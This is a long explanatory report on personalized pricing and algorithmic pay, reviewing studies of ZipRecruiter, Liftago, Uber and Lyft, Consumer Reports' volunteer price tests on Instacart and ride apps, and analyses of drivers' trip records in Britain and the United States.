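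Using more data did not always increase customers' losses. Prices based only on the benefits an employer offered left customers almost $1 each worse off than prices that also used the type of company and the number of openings. But adding the job's category or state reduced consumer surplus. A regulator that simply told companies to use fewer facts could therefore leave customers worse off. To choose the right facts, it would need demand estimates that usually only the company has.

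Even with all six groups of answers, ZipRecruiter's predicted profit was only 30 percent of what it could have earned if it had known exactly how much each employer was willing to pay. The employers had knowingly supplied all of this information, and Dubé and Misra used no data from cookies or other tracking.

Tracking people's web browsing may be worth much more to a seller than knowing basic facts about them. Shiller (2020) estimates that personalizing prices with browsing histories would raise a seller's profit by 12.99 percent, while using demographics alone would raise it by 0.25 percent. If these figures are right, a company that stopped using age and income but kept browsing histories would probably lose little profit.

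Shiller's estimates come from a simulation, and no subscriber saw a personalized price. *First Degree Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, identifies the product as a Netflix subscription. Browsing histories helped predict who subscribed, but Shiller used an economic model to estimate how people would respond to other prices and had no randomized prices to check it against. Shiller also considers two feasible rules against price gouging and finds that they would improve total consumer surplus modestly at best.

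### Riders who trade money for time

ZipRecruiter could sign up more employers at almost no cost, but a ride-share company that attracts more riders also has to pay more drivers. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) examines both sides of the market using records from Liftago, a ride-hailing app in Prague. The researchers used riders' and drivers' choices to estimate their preferences, then simulated other ways of setting prices, rather than running a randomized experiment.

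When someone requests a trip on Liftago, the app typically asks four nearby taxi drivers to bid. The rider sees each bid with the expected wait, the car and the driver's rating, and chooses one or none. Suppose one driver offers the trip for $8 with a nine-minute wait, and another, with a similar car and rating, offers it for $9 with a four-minute wait. A rider who takes the $9 trip pays $1 more to save five minutes, so she values her time at $12 an hour or more. If she later refuses to pay $1.50 to save five minutes, she probably values it at less than $18 an hour.

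Riders' real choices are not perfectly consistent, but Buchholz and colleagues had data on 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids, with many riders appearing repeatedly. They estimate that riders valued their time at $13.21 an hour on average, and that the top quarter valued it about 3.5 times as much as the bottom quarter. Most of the variation came from lasting differences between riders that the hour and place of the trip did not explain, so an app would need riders' histories to detect them.

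Liftago normally takes 10 percent of the winning bid. In the simulation, Liftago sets fares and driver pay itself, either without data on individual riders or with estimates of how much each one cares about price and waiting. The table covers evening trips on the app's most common route.

| | Drivers bid, app takes 10% | App sets fares without rider data | App sets personal fares |
|---|---|---|---|
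| Requests that end in a ride | 62.6% | 47.1% | 50.5% |
| Average fare | $6.18 | $6.63 | $6.57 |
| Riders' surplus | $1,109,000 | $739,000 | $722,000 |
| Drivers' profit | $1,093,000 | $259,000 | $293,000 |
| App's profit | $417,000 | $1,171,000 | $1,262,000 |

Riders and drivers lose most when the app takes control of prices, before it uses any personal data. Uber and Lyft already set their own fares, so the relevant change for them is the use of rider data. In the simulation, adding that data lowers riders' surplus by about 2 percent and raises the app's profit by 8 percent and drivers' profit by 13 percent.

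Riders lose slightly on average, but about 62.5 percent of them gain. Surplus nearly triples for those most sensitive to both price and waiting, because the app cuts their fares enough to attract them. Surplus falls by half for those least sensitive to both.

Drivers gain mainly because the lower fares lead to more trips. But the simulation assumes that the app has a lot of information about riders and much less about drivers. It has the range of drivers' costs but not each driver's own cost for a trip, which includes the other work she gives up, so it has to pay her enough that she has no reason to overstate that cost. An app that could also estimate the lowest pay each driver would accept might keep some of this money.

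The bids suggest that estimates of individual drivers' costs would be valuable. Buchholz and colleagues put drivers' average cost at $7.28 a trip, with a standard deviation of $2.30, and found that costs varied much more between drivers than between hours or neighborhoods.

Liftago could also charge more for cars that arrive sooner, without using anyone's history. Compared with setting fares without rider data, this would raise riders' surplus by 1.7 percent and the app's profit by 0.7 percent, but lower drivers' profit by about 4 percent. Lyft and Uber already offer such choices, including a discount for riders willing to wait.

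In the simulation, rival apps don't change their prices in response. That simplification is reasonable for Prague, where Liftago was the dominant app at the time, but less so for American cities where Uber and Lyft compete.

### How much drivers differ

A platform gains from personalized pay only if drivers respond differently to the same offer. Uber has worked with economists on several experiments that measure these responses. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2018, *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap*) offered randomly chosen drivers in Boston and Houston a week without Uber's fee. On the same fares, a driver who normally gave up 20 percent would earn 25 percent more, and one who gave up 28 percent would earn 39 percent more. About 60 percent of the drivers accepted.

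In Houston in the spring of 2017, when Lyft was not operating there, women worked about 7 percent more hours for each 10 percent increase in pay, and men about 3 percent more. *Uber vs. Taxi*, by Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, found that drivers in Boston, where most could also work for Lyft, worked about 12 percent more hours for the same increase. Some of that difference may reflect other features of the two cities.

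Lyft's car requirements allow a closer comparison because they kept some Uber drivers from switching. In Boston, Lyft required a 2004 model or newer, while Uber accepted cars from 2001 on. In a newer version of the study, *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen report that access to one competing app nearly doubled drivers' response to Uber's pay.

They use these responses to calculate how far a profit-maximizing company would set pay below the value of drivers' work. The gap would be 68 percent for drivers with no other app and about 50 percent for those with one. These figures do not measure what Uber paid. Uber's fee for the drivers in the experiments was between 20 and 28 percent.

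The calculations also depend on how existing drivers changed their hours over a short period. Fisher, using public data, estimates a response several times larger, which implies that Uber has much less power. People may take months to sign up or quit, and a week's bonus would not capture those decisions. The experiments also depended on Uber's cooperation. Caldwell and Oehlsen disclose that Caldwell worked under a data agreement between MIT and Uber and Oehlsen is a former Uber employee.

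Caldwell and Oehlsen studied whether a company with power over pay would benefit from paying women less. They found that it would not, because women were at least as responsive as men to what Uber paid. By the same reasoning, a company could benefit from paying less to drivers who respond weakly to pay, whatever their sex, because it would lose little work by doing so.

A much larger experiment covered 333,172 Uber drivers in Boston, Chicago and San Francisco between October 2016 and March 2018. Twice a week, Uber randomly selected drivers to receive a slightly higher fare multiplier during certain hours, such as 1.2 instead of 1.1. *Reservation Wages and Workers' Valuation of Job Flexibility* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the results to estimate that an extra $10 an hour would make a driver 27 percent more likely to work in a given hour.

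The response varied widely around that average. Combining drivers' sex, four age groups and the 168 hours of the week gave 1,344 groups. The response at the 75th percentile of these groups was almost six times that at the 25th, although some of the spread may be noise.

Chen, Ding and colleagues also used a model to estimate the lowest hourly pay drivers would accept. The average was 106 percent higher for women than for men. Among drivers of the same age and sex, those who drove only occasionally required much more than full-time drivers. A platform that paid each driver the least they would accept would therefore tend to pay full-time drivers the least.

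The same study shows why a platform might want to randomize pay before personalizing it. In estimates made without the experiment, drivers seemed to respond much less to pay than they did. Concerts and bad weather can increase demand for rides while making driving harder, so high pay often coincides with hours when many drivers would rather stay home.

### From groups of drivers to one driver

Uber has also offered drivers different bonuses for the same number of trips. In one large US city in the second half of 2017, twice a week it offered drivers a lump sum for completing a set number of trips. According to Caldwell and Oehlsen, the target depended on how much each driver worked. Drivers with the same target could receive either a high or a low bonus offer. After accounting for past driving, Caldwell and Oehlsen found no systematic difference between the two groups, as one would expect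 if Uber had assigned the offers at random.

Varying the size of the bonus therefore resembles a randomized price test, while choosing which drivers to target is closer to personalized pay. Uber could have used the results to learn which kinds of drivers need a large bonus, but the study doesn't show whether it did. All of these Uber experiments took place before January 2021, so the FTC's request for pricing and pay tests does not cover them.

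A platform can't learn from experiments alone what one particular driver will accept. *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (2026) considers a meal-delivery platform that wants to test nine bonus offers on five groups of couriers. The platform needs 1,024 weekly observations of each offer in each group, and each group has 512 couriers per week. The test therefore needs 9,216 observations per group and would take 18 weeks, longer than the bonus campaign it is supposed to guide. The paper proposes combining a short pilot with couriers' past records, and tests this method on simulated couriers.

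One courier provides only one such observation a week, so the same test on her alone would take 177 years. To estimate the lowest pay she would accept, a platform has to rely heavily on how other couriers with similar records behaved. Its estimates may be accurate on average but badly wrong for her.

Experiments on a small share of drivers can also miss effects on the whole market. In 2024, Lyft began phasing in a guarantee that drivers would receive a minimum share of what riders pay. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) finds that the resulting change in driver activity led riders to open the app more often and complete more of the rides they requested. Paying a few hundred extra drivers to work probably wouldn't shorten waits enough to have this effect. For the same reason, a small test of lower pay could underestimate how many rides a platform would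 lose by cutting pay for all its drivers.

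## Volunteer tests of prices on Instacart, Uber and Lyft

ZipRecruiter and Uber gave economists access to their records, so the researchers knew how each person's price or pay was set. Outsiders don't have that access, but they can ask many people to look up the same purchase at the same moment and compare the prices they see. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and services, has organized two large tests of this kind, one of grocery prices on Instacart in September 2025 and one of Uber and Lyft fares in March and April 2026.

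### One basket of groceries, several totals

Consumer Reports ran the Instacart test with two progressive groups, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the journalism organization More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes five sessions, each at a different store. The stores were three Safeways (one in Seattle and two in Washington, D.C.) and two Targets (in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio).

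In four of the sessions, researchers guided volunteers over a video call as they added the same 18 to 20 items to their Instacart carts. The volunteers chose in-store pickup at Safeway and entered the store's address when shopping from Target, so that delivery to their homes couldn't affect the prices. Then they took screenshots and left without buying anything. For the fifth session, volunteers gathered in a conference room about a mile from one of the Washington stores. Their results looked the same as those from the video calls, which suggests that the shoppers' locations did not cause the differences.

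The researchers could use the prices from 193 of the 437 people who took part. Many of the others had left out an item, picked the wrong size of box or chosen the wrong store. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Americans, but prices from two shoppers are enough to show that a store has more than one price for the same item.

The researchers found more than one price for 74 percent of the items. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Among the items with more than one price, the gap between the lowest and the highest averaged 13 percent and reached 23 percent.

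Basket totals varied less, by about 7 percent on average, partly because a quarter of the items cost everyone the same. In Seattle, the same groceries came to $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. The same people also didn't see all the high prices. One shopper with the cheapest cart overall saw the highest prices for peanut butter and baby carrots.

In Saint Paul, 97 percent of the shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for each item. This pattern suggests that Instacart sorted customers into a few groups rather than calculating a separate price for each person, but the pattern alone can't show whether it assigned them at random or based on what it knew about them.

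The researchers asked volunteers about their age, race, gender and income and, in the Target sessions only, how often they used Instacart. None of these predicted the prices the volunteers saw. If basket totals varied about as much at the other stores as in North Canton, comparing one half of the 193 shoppers with the other would usually have revealed a 1 percent difference, or about a dollar per basket. The researchers could have missed a smaller effect, or one that depended on something they did not ask about, such as browsing history.

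### Instacart's explanation and the end of its price tests

Instacart's account fits most of these results. In a reply to the investigation, Instacart said it randomly assigned customers to groups based on product category and store, and temporarily showed some a slightly higher price than before and others a slightly lower one. It said neither it nor its retail partners used personal, demographic or behavioral information about individuals to set item prices. If so, these were randomized price tests, not personalized pricing.

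The tests used software from Eversight, a company Instacart bought in 2022. Retailers had been able to run price tests on the platform since 2023, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*. Groundwork Collaborative quotes marketing material in which Instacart told retailers that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that each shopper sees small changes on only a few products. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a grocery store's sales by 1 to 3 percent and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2 to 5 percent.

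*Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a set of slides for a United Nations working group, reports four to eight price groups per store, which is harder to reconcile with Instacart's description. If Instacart had assigned shoppers separately for each product category, there should have been many more groups. Four categories with three price levels each would give 81 combinations, and few of the 45 or so shoppers in a typical video session would have matched on every item. A single assignment probably covered most of the basket. That assignment could still have been random, but a shopper in an expensive group would have paid more for many items at once, so the differences would have been less likely to cancel out.

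Instacart also said that most customers see the standard price, while Gardner and Gedye reply that 92 percent of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. The 92 percent figure comes from the Seattle store, where 62 percent of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices. If $4.89 was the standard price, both statements could be true, because most people paid that and a minority got a temporary discount. In North Canton, nearly 63 percent saw one of the two lowest totals. The testers did not know the prices before the experiment, so they couldn't tell whether it raised or lowered what shoppers paid on average.

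This also affects the most widely repeated number from the investigation, a possible cost of about $1,200 a year for a household of four. To get it, Groundwork Collaborative applied the 7 percent variation to $17,424, the amount Instacart says such a household spends on groceries a year. But the totals it lists suggest that 7 percent is roughly the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive basket. A family would pay $1,200 more only if it always landed in the most expensive group and was compared with a family that always landed in the cheapest.

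In North Canton, the average shopper's total was about 2 percent above the lowest total, which would come to roughly $350 over a year. Instacart called the $1,200 estimate "completely wrong" and objected to projecting short tests of one unusual basket over a whole year.

The Target results do not show how Target sets prices in its own stores or on its website. Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be. It said ten retail partners, which it did not name, were also running price tests. In November 2025, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

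Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform on 22 December 2025 and stopped retailers from using Eversight to run them. This was thirteen days after the findings came out and five days after Reuters reported an FTC investigation. Instacart promised that two families shopping for the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores.

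They and food brands can also still test promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioral data to decide on such offers. So although Instacart has ended the tests it described as random, it still allows discounts that can depend on a shopper's behavior.

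### The same ride at almost the same time

Ride fares are harder to compare than grocery prices because they can change within seconds. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), published in mid-June and later corrected, describes tests with 174 volunteers. They priced 30 routes in 17 states, half on Uber and half on Lyft, by entering the same pickup and drop-off points and taking screenshots of the offers. They generally recorded each route within six minutes of one another, often within the same minute. Other volunteers met in Portland, Oregon, where they bought identical rides and compared their receipts with the drivers'.

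Between 33 and 65 people took part in each of the three online sessions, according to Derek Kravitz, the lead reporter, in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). Only some had location services turned on, and not all belonged to Uber One, Uber's paid membership program. This makes the price differences harder to interpret, because Uber says memberships can affect prices.

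Across the 30 routes, the median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4 percent. On an 18-mile Lyft trip across the Kansas City area, about half of the 55 volunteers saw a fare of roughly $40, but seven saw less than $31 and six saw about $50 to $65. Fares were more consistent on a trip from Manhattan to Queens, where 17 of 29 riders saw an Uber fare between $47.94 and $47.96.

The gap between the lowest and highest price depends heavily on a few unusual quotes, and it tends to grow as more people join a test. If one rider in twenty gets an unusual fare, a group of eight has about a one-in-three chance of including such a rider, while a group of 50 has a chance above 90 percent.

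The median gap is sensitive to a few quotes. Consumer Reports corrected it from 49.8 to 42.4 percent after removing one volunteer's five quotes. The volunteer had accidentally looked up Uber Reserve trips, which riders book in advance and usually cost more.

Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), which predates the correction, uses a measure that favors the company. In the partial data Uber received, more than 80 percent of fares before discounts were within 5 percent of the median for their route. Consumer Reports found at least two clusters of prices at least 5 percent apart on every route. Both findings can be true if most riders saw similar fares and a minority saw very different ones.

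In a smaller test for CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms?* (2026), eight people in a Los Angeles conference room looked up five rides at the same time, and their fares often differed by only a couple of cents. A test of eight people could easily miss a fare that few riders get, but the result suggests that large differences are not routine for riders in the same place at the same time. One tester found a much larger difference between the apps, with a trip to Newport Beach costing nearly $60 less on Lyft than on Uber.

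Discounts explain much of the spread in fares that Consumer Reports found. On two of its routes, many volunteers recorded their fares in the same minute, so the fares before and after discounts are easy to compare.

| Route and time | Riders | Fares before discounts | Fares after discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Phoenix area, 5:47 p.m. | 18 | About $55 to $60 | $41.21 to $56.96 |
| Lyft, Atlanta, 8:26 p.m. | 37 | Mostly $12.92 to $12.94, or $14.99 | $2.28 to $14.99 |

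In Phoenix, the highest fare was about 9 percent above the lowest before discounts and 38 percent above it after discounts. In Atlanta, the gap grew from 16 percent to more than 500 percent. Uber and Lyft deny that they personalize base fares, and Consumer Reports does not dispute this, but both companies acknowledge using personal data to choose promotions. Some of these fare differences could therefore count as personalized pricing under the wider definition, which includes individualized promotions, even if base fares reflect only market conditions.

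### Fares with a crossed-out price

Nearly half of the Uber and Lyft prices in the test came with an advertised discount or saving. Researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, analyzed millions of US rides and found that the share with an advertised discount rose between 2023 and 2025, from 8.5 to 11.67 percent on Uber and from 1.9 to 21.25 percent on Lyft.

Consumer Reports judged 12.4 percent of the discounts in its test to be fake. It explained in a July letter to the FTC that the discounted price in these cases was still higher than the median price among riders who had no discount (Consumer Reports, 2026). Uber objects that a genuine discount can fail this test. If the median fare is $10 and a rider's fare is $12 because of market conditions at that moment, a $1 promotion lowers her fare to $11, which is still above the median.

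Uber's figures give a rough idea of how often this could happen. If just under 20 percent of fares before discounts are more than 5 percent away from the median, and half of those are above it, up to one in ten riders with a genuine 5 percent discount would still pay more than the median, which isn't far below 12.4 percent. Larger discounts would leave fewer riders paying more than the median, so ordinary variation may not explain all of the 12.4 percent, but it is weak evidence that one discount in eight was fake.

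Individual routes provide better evidence. On one Florida route, a volunteer named Tessa saw an Uber fare of $65.95 next to a crossed-out price of $82.08. Another volunteer, Chuck, saw $65.95 with no discount, and 40 other riders saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. If the market fare had been $82.08 when Tessa asked, it would be a strange coincidence that her discount brought it within cents of the other riders' fares. On a short trip in Miami, 19 of the 24 riders with an advertised discount saw fares within a dollar of $14.95, a fare that another rider saw without a promotion.

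M. Keith Chen, an economist who helped create Uber's surge pricing, told Consumer Reports that its data showed a baseline price. Uber maintains that there isn't one. Offers like Tessa's came with the message "Fares lower than usual", and Uber says that a crossed-out price next to this message is a comparison with past fares and does not advertise a discount. That would explain why Tessa's fare matched everyone else's, but not why Chuck saw no crossed-out price.

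Tessa and Chuck would have paid the same fare, so the question is whether riders misunderstand the offer, not whether Uber personalized the fare. The Instacart researchers found something similar in Seattle. Every shopper saw saltine crackers on sale for $3.99, but the crossed-out price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, so the advertised saving ranged from 33 to 40 percent depending on the shopper.

In the CBS test, one rider had a 5 percent Lyft promotion for a trip to The Grove, a shopping center, but the fare was still about 50 cents higher than for riders without a promotion. Lyft says that its discounts are real and its base price is consistent across accounts. This was only one case among eight people, and a change in the fare between two requests could also explain the difference.

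### Timing, location and the test itself

Uber's main objection is that two requests for the same route are different trips if riders make them at different moments. A screenshot shows the time only to the minute, while fares can change within seconds. Uber also holds each rider's fare steady for a while to give the rider time to decide. Two people could therefore request fares at different times, get different prices and still take their screenshots in the same minute.

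In Atlanta, for example, most riders saw a fare of either about $12.93 or $14.99 before discounts. Lyft might have raised the fare partway through the minute or divided riders into two groups. The testers could have checked if they had recorded the time of each request to the second. If Lyft had raised the fare, all the lower fares would have come before the higher ones, while two groups of riders would probably have left the fares mixed together.

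Both companies also argue that the test could have raised fares, because dozens of people looking up the same trip can resemble a surge in demand. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who has audited both companies' pricing for San Francisco, doubts that a few dozen people could have such a large effect, since most of the test routes were in large, busy places. The order of requests would also help check this explanation, because later fares should tend to be higher than earlier ones if the test pushed up demand.

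Location is another possible cause. Uber says that GPS errors can make two phones lying side by side seem up to 32 feet apart, which can change the estimated route and pickup time. This probably mattered less in the online sessions, where volunteers typed in the pickup address, though Uber found that two of them had entered the wrong address.

Location can also affect fares. Consumer Reports cites research finding that Uber charged more for trips to and from expensive hotels, and that Uber and Lyft both charged more for Chicago trips tied to lower-income and nonwhite neighborhoods. Lyft called the Chicago study "deeply flawed". Even if the study is right, everyone traveling those routes could pay the same higher fare.

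Uber found the errors by matching Consumer Reports' anonymized data to its own records. Kravitz says the company identified all 174 volunteers, even though they had only looked up fares in the online sessions without booking rides. To match people this way, Uber must keep detailed records of the fares it shows, and those records could probably show how much of each gap came from timing, location or a promotion.

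### How to test for personalization from outside

A tester without access to company records has to design the test to separate these causes. Volunteers' own accounts differ in too many ways at once, including their ride histories, phones, memberships and past use of promotions. A better test would use accounts that differ in only one respect, along with pairs of accounts that match completely.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a ride app charges people more if they rarely refuse high fares. She sets up 40 accounts that accept almost every fare and 40 that regularly turn down expensive ones. The phones are the same model and run the same version of the app, and none of the accounts has a membership. A program requests the same trip on every phone at the same second and records the fare before and after any promotion. Between requests, the tester moves the phones at random.

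The identical accounts serve as a control. If two accounts with the same history typically differ by $2 on a single request, a $2 difference between an account that accepts high fares and one that refuses them is not evidence of personalization. Different causes of price differences should also produce different patterns.

| Cause of a price gap | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Timing | Identical accounts differ too, and the gap shrinks as requests get closer together |
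| Location | The higher fare stays with the spot when two phones trade places |
| Randomized price test | Some identical accounts keep differing, but no trait predicts which one pays more |
| Promotion | Fares match before the discount but not after it |
| Personal data | Accounts with one history pay more on average than accounts with the other |

The last two rows can overlap, since a company may use personal data to decide who gets a promotion. To check for this, the tester would compare both the average discount and the average fare between the two sets of accounts.

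Repeating the requests helps average out differences in timing. If the gap between two accounts' fares varies with a standard deviation of $2 for reasons unrelated to the accounts' histories, the average gap would be uncertain by about 70 cents over eight requests and about 14 cents over 200.

More requests from the same accounts don't help if the app permanently assigns each account to a price group. Suppose it randomly puts half the accounts on a $20 fare and half on a $22 fare. An account that accepts high fares and one that refuses them would have an even chance of landing in different groups, in which case their fares would differ by $2 on every request. A tester with only those two accounts could easily mistake a randomized test for personalization. With 40 accounts of each kind, the two average fares would typically differ by only about 20 cents by chance, so a $1 difference would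 be strong evidence that the accounts' histories affected their fares.

Building realistic histories is expensive. If each of the 80 accounts needed 30 rides at $20, the rides alone would cost $48,000. A cheaper approach would be to recruit regular riders and randomly choose half of them to refuse high fares for a month, then have everyone look up the same trips. Random assignment would spread other differences in their histories across the two halves. In either design, the company must not recognize the test accounts during the test. Uber identified Consumer Reports' volunteers after their test, which suggests that preventing this could be difficult.

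The same design could work for airline fares and for the prices on Walmart's and Target's own websites, which neither Consumer Reports investigation covered. Identical pairs would be especially useful for airlines, because another customer's purchase can change the fare between two searches. Grocery and general retail prices usually change less often, so timing would matter less.

Even a clear result would not establish why a price was higher. If riders who accept high fares pay $1 more, the app may be estimating their willingness to pay or using their history to predict something else, such as how often they cancel. Only the first fits the FTC's August 2026 definition. A test that found no gap would be just as limited, because it would cover only the trait the tester varied.

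## What drivers' records show about algorithmic pay

Riders can compare fares by looking up the same trip on several phones at once, but drivers can't easily compare pay this way. A trip offer usually expires after 15 to 30 seconds and often arrives while the driver is on the road. For these reasons, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) decided against collecting screenshots of offers for *FairFare*. Most of the evidence on drivers' pay comes instead from records of completed trips.

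### From a published rate to an upfront offer

When Uber started in the UK, fares depended on the distance and duration of the trip. Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25, so a driver could work out what any trip should pay. In 2020 Uber began fixing fares before each trip in the UK, the Netherlands and other European markets, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a web page recruiting drivers for a lawsuit against the company. Uber later separated drivers' pay from riders' fares, so its share now varies from trip to trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) dates that separation to early 2023 in London, while the web page puts it in 2022.

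Suppose a trip covers 10 miles and takes 25 minutes, and the published rates are $1.20 a mile and 32 cents a minute. The rider pays $20, the driver receives $15 and the platform keeps $5. With upfront offers, two trips of exactly this length might look quite different. (All of these figures are hypothetical.)

| | Rider pays | Driver receives | Platform keeps | Platform's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
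| Published rate, any time | $20.00 | $15.00 | $5.00 | 25% |
| Upfront offer, Friday evening | $24.00 | $13.20 | $10.80 | 45% |
| Upfront offer, Tuesday morning | $16.00 | $15.20 | $0.80 | 5% |

The platform's share of the two upfront trips still averages 25 percent, and riders still pay $40 in total. But the platform keeps $11.60 instead of $10, because it takes the higher percentage from the larger fare. The driver's total falls from $30 to $28.40.

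The pay in this example doesn't depend on who is driving. The platform might pay less on Friday evening because more drivers are working. But with upfront offers, the platform could easily add a personal adjustment, and a driver would have trouble noticing it. A driver offered $14 for this trip could use the published rate to calculate that a dollar was missing, but without a published rate she has nothing to compare the offer with.

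An Uber driver can't compare her pay with the rider's fare. Uber removed fares from UK drivers' weekly earnings reports and bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Around the start of 2025, it began showing drivers the average share of fares it keeps each week, but not its share of each trip.

Binns and colleagues list some of the factors behind Uber's upfront fares and pay: the pickup and drop-off points, the time, and the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel. Uber has not disclosed the others. The chance of cancellation is a personal factor if Uber estimates it from a driver's own past cancellations, but not if Uber uses the rate for all drivers in that area at that hour.

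Delivery workers have gone through similar changes. Binns and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a new pay algorithm at Shipt, Target's grocery delivery service, affected some workers' pay differently from others'. The TUC (2026), the British federation of trade unions, complains that dynamic pay can give two workers different amounts for the same task, and one worker different amounts for identical tasks on different days. Changes in demand could easily explain why pay differs between days, but they are a less convincing explanation when it differs between two workers in the same place at the same moment.

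### The records of 258 British drivers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European and British data protection law, lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, used this right on behalf of individual drivers to obtain their records from Uber, typically 40 to 45 files per driver. Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford combined the records of 258 drivers, most of them in London, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

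Hourly pay depends on which hours are counted as work. A British employment tribunal ruled that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available for trips, but Uber counts only the time they spend driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. The table compares average hourly pay in the years before and after Uber introduced dynamic pay. The figures are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

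| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for trips | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Longer waits explain most of the 14 percent fall in pay per available hour. The figures imply that drivers spent about 60 percent of their available time driving to or carrying passengers before the change, and 53 percent afterward. If that share had stayed at 60 percent, pay would have fallen only to about £21.54 an hour, so longer waits account for roughly £2.48 of the £3.14 drop.

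Drivers can wait longer for trips because a company signs up more drivers, as some drivers in the study believed had happened, or because higher fares discourage riders. Either would lower drivers' hourly earnings even without personalized pay.

Uber has said its share of fares remained stable for years, and its average share of each trip did stay at 25 percent. But the median rose to 29 percent, and Uber's share of individual trips ranged from below zero to more than 50 percent. Uber kept a larger share of higher fares, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips.

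Binns and colleagues also calculated how much Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver but before its other costs. This rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 in January 2020 to February 2022 to £11.70 in March 2023 to October 2024. The comparison omits the year in between because the files did not contain usable passenger fares for it. The earlier period includes the pandemic, and if the amounts are not adjusted for inflation, rising prices would explain part of the increase.

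For 114 drivers, the records covered the full year before and the full year after the change. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. The two groups earned similar amounts before the change and diverged afterward, but some of that divergence was inevitable because the researchers grouped drivers by whether their pay later fell or rose.

Neither hours worked nor years of experience clearly separated the drivers whose pay held up or rose from those whose pay fell. The first group tended to accept slightly more of the trips Uber offered them. Uber could still be making lower offers to drivers who accept almost anything, because a driver who accepts more trips also waits less, so her hourly pay could rise even if each offer were lower.

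### How well the trip explains the pay

Binns and colleagues also tested whether past trips could predict later pay, using statistical models trained on more than 60 variables, including distance, duration, time of day and whether the trip was to an airport. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average pay for every trip. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Binns and colleagues suggest that dynamic pay may have made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful.

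Their other results make that less convincing. A model trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on trips from 2024, and one trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on trips from 2023. If pay had stopped following its old patterns, these older models should have failed too. Something else, such as a change in how Uber recorded one of the variables, may have caused the failures in the other models.

The same exercise is a rough test for personalized pay, although Binns and colleagues did not design it as one. A model trained and tested on 2024 trips scored 0.89, about the same as the equivalent model for 2018, when pay still followed a published rate. If Uber had begun making large adjustments for individual drivers, a model that used only trip data should have become less accurate.

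Smaller adjustments could still have gone unnoticed. If pay per trip varied with a standard deviation of £8, a score of 0.89 would mean that predictions were typically off by about £2.65. Uber could pay some drivers £1 less per trip without changing the score much.

The 258 drivers are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. They had signed up with an organization that campaigns on drivers' pay, so they may be more likely to have had problems with Uber. Binns and colleagues note that they can't separate the effects of dynamic pay from those of changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

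### Trip records from American drivers

Calacci and colleagues worked with a Colorado drivers' union to build FairFare, a tool that collects drivers' trip and payment histories. By November 2024, it had records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers, going back to January 2017. On average, the platform charged riders $24.71 per ride and took a fee of $7.44, or 30 percent of the charge, while drivers received $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips.

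Counting everything except the driver's base pay would raise the platform's share to 45 percent on the same rides, but that figure includes tips and presumably taxes and tolls. The averages also combine years before and after upfront offers became common, so they can't show how that change affected pay.

According to Calacci and colleagues, an earlier study by Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' organization, used records of 12,000 rides from 55 California drivers to estimate that they earned $6.20 an hour after expenses. This estimate isn't comparable with the British figures, which do not subtract expenses. A low average also doesn't show whether drivers received different offers for the same work.

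*Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) describes an analysis by Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, of about 50,000 rides by three veteran Uber drivers in Florida and Texas. In Uber's early years, the drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar that passengers paid. That fell to about 60 cents after Uber cut pay ahead of its 2019 stock market listing. Uber began introducing upfront pricing in the United States in mid-2022, and Sellers reports that by 2026 drivers in many American cities were getting less than half of the fare.

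Following the same drivers for a decade rules out changes in who drives for Uber as an explanation for the trend. But three drivers are too few to establish an average for American cities. A driver's share of the fare can also fall without a pay cut. A $12 payment is 60 percent of a $20 fare but 48 percent of a $25 fare. Sellers reports that pay stagnated after mid-2022 while fares kept rising.

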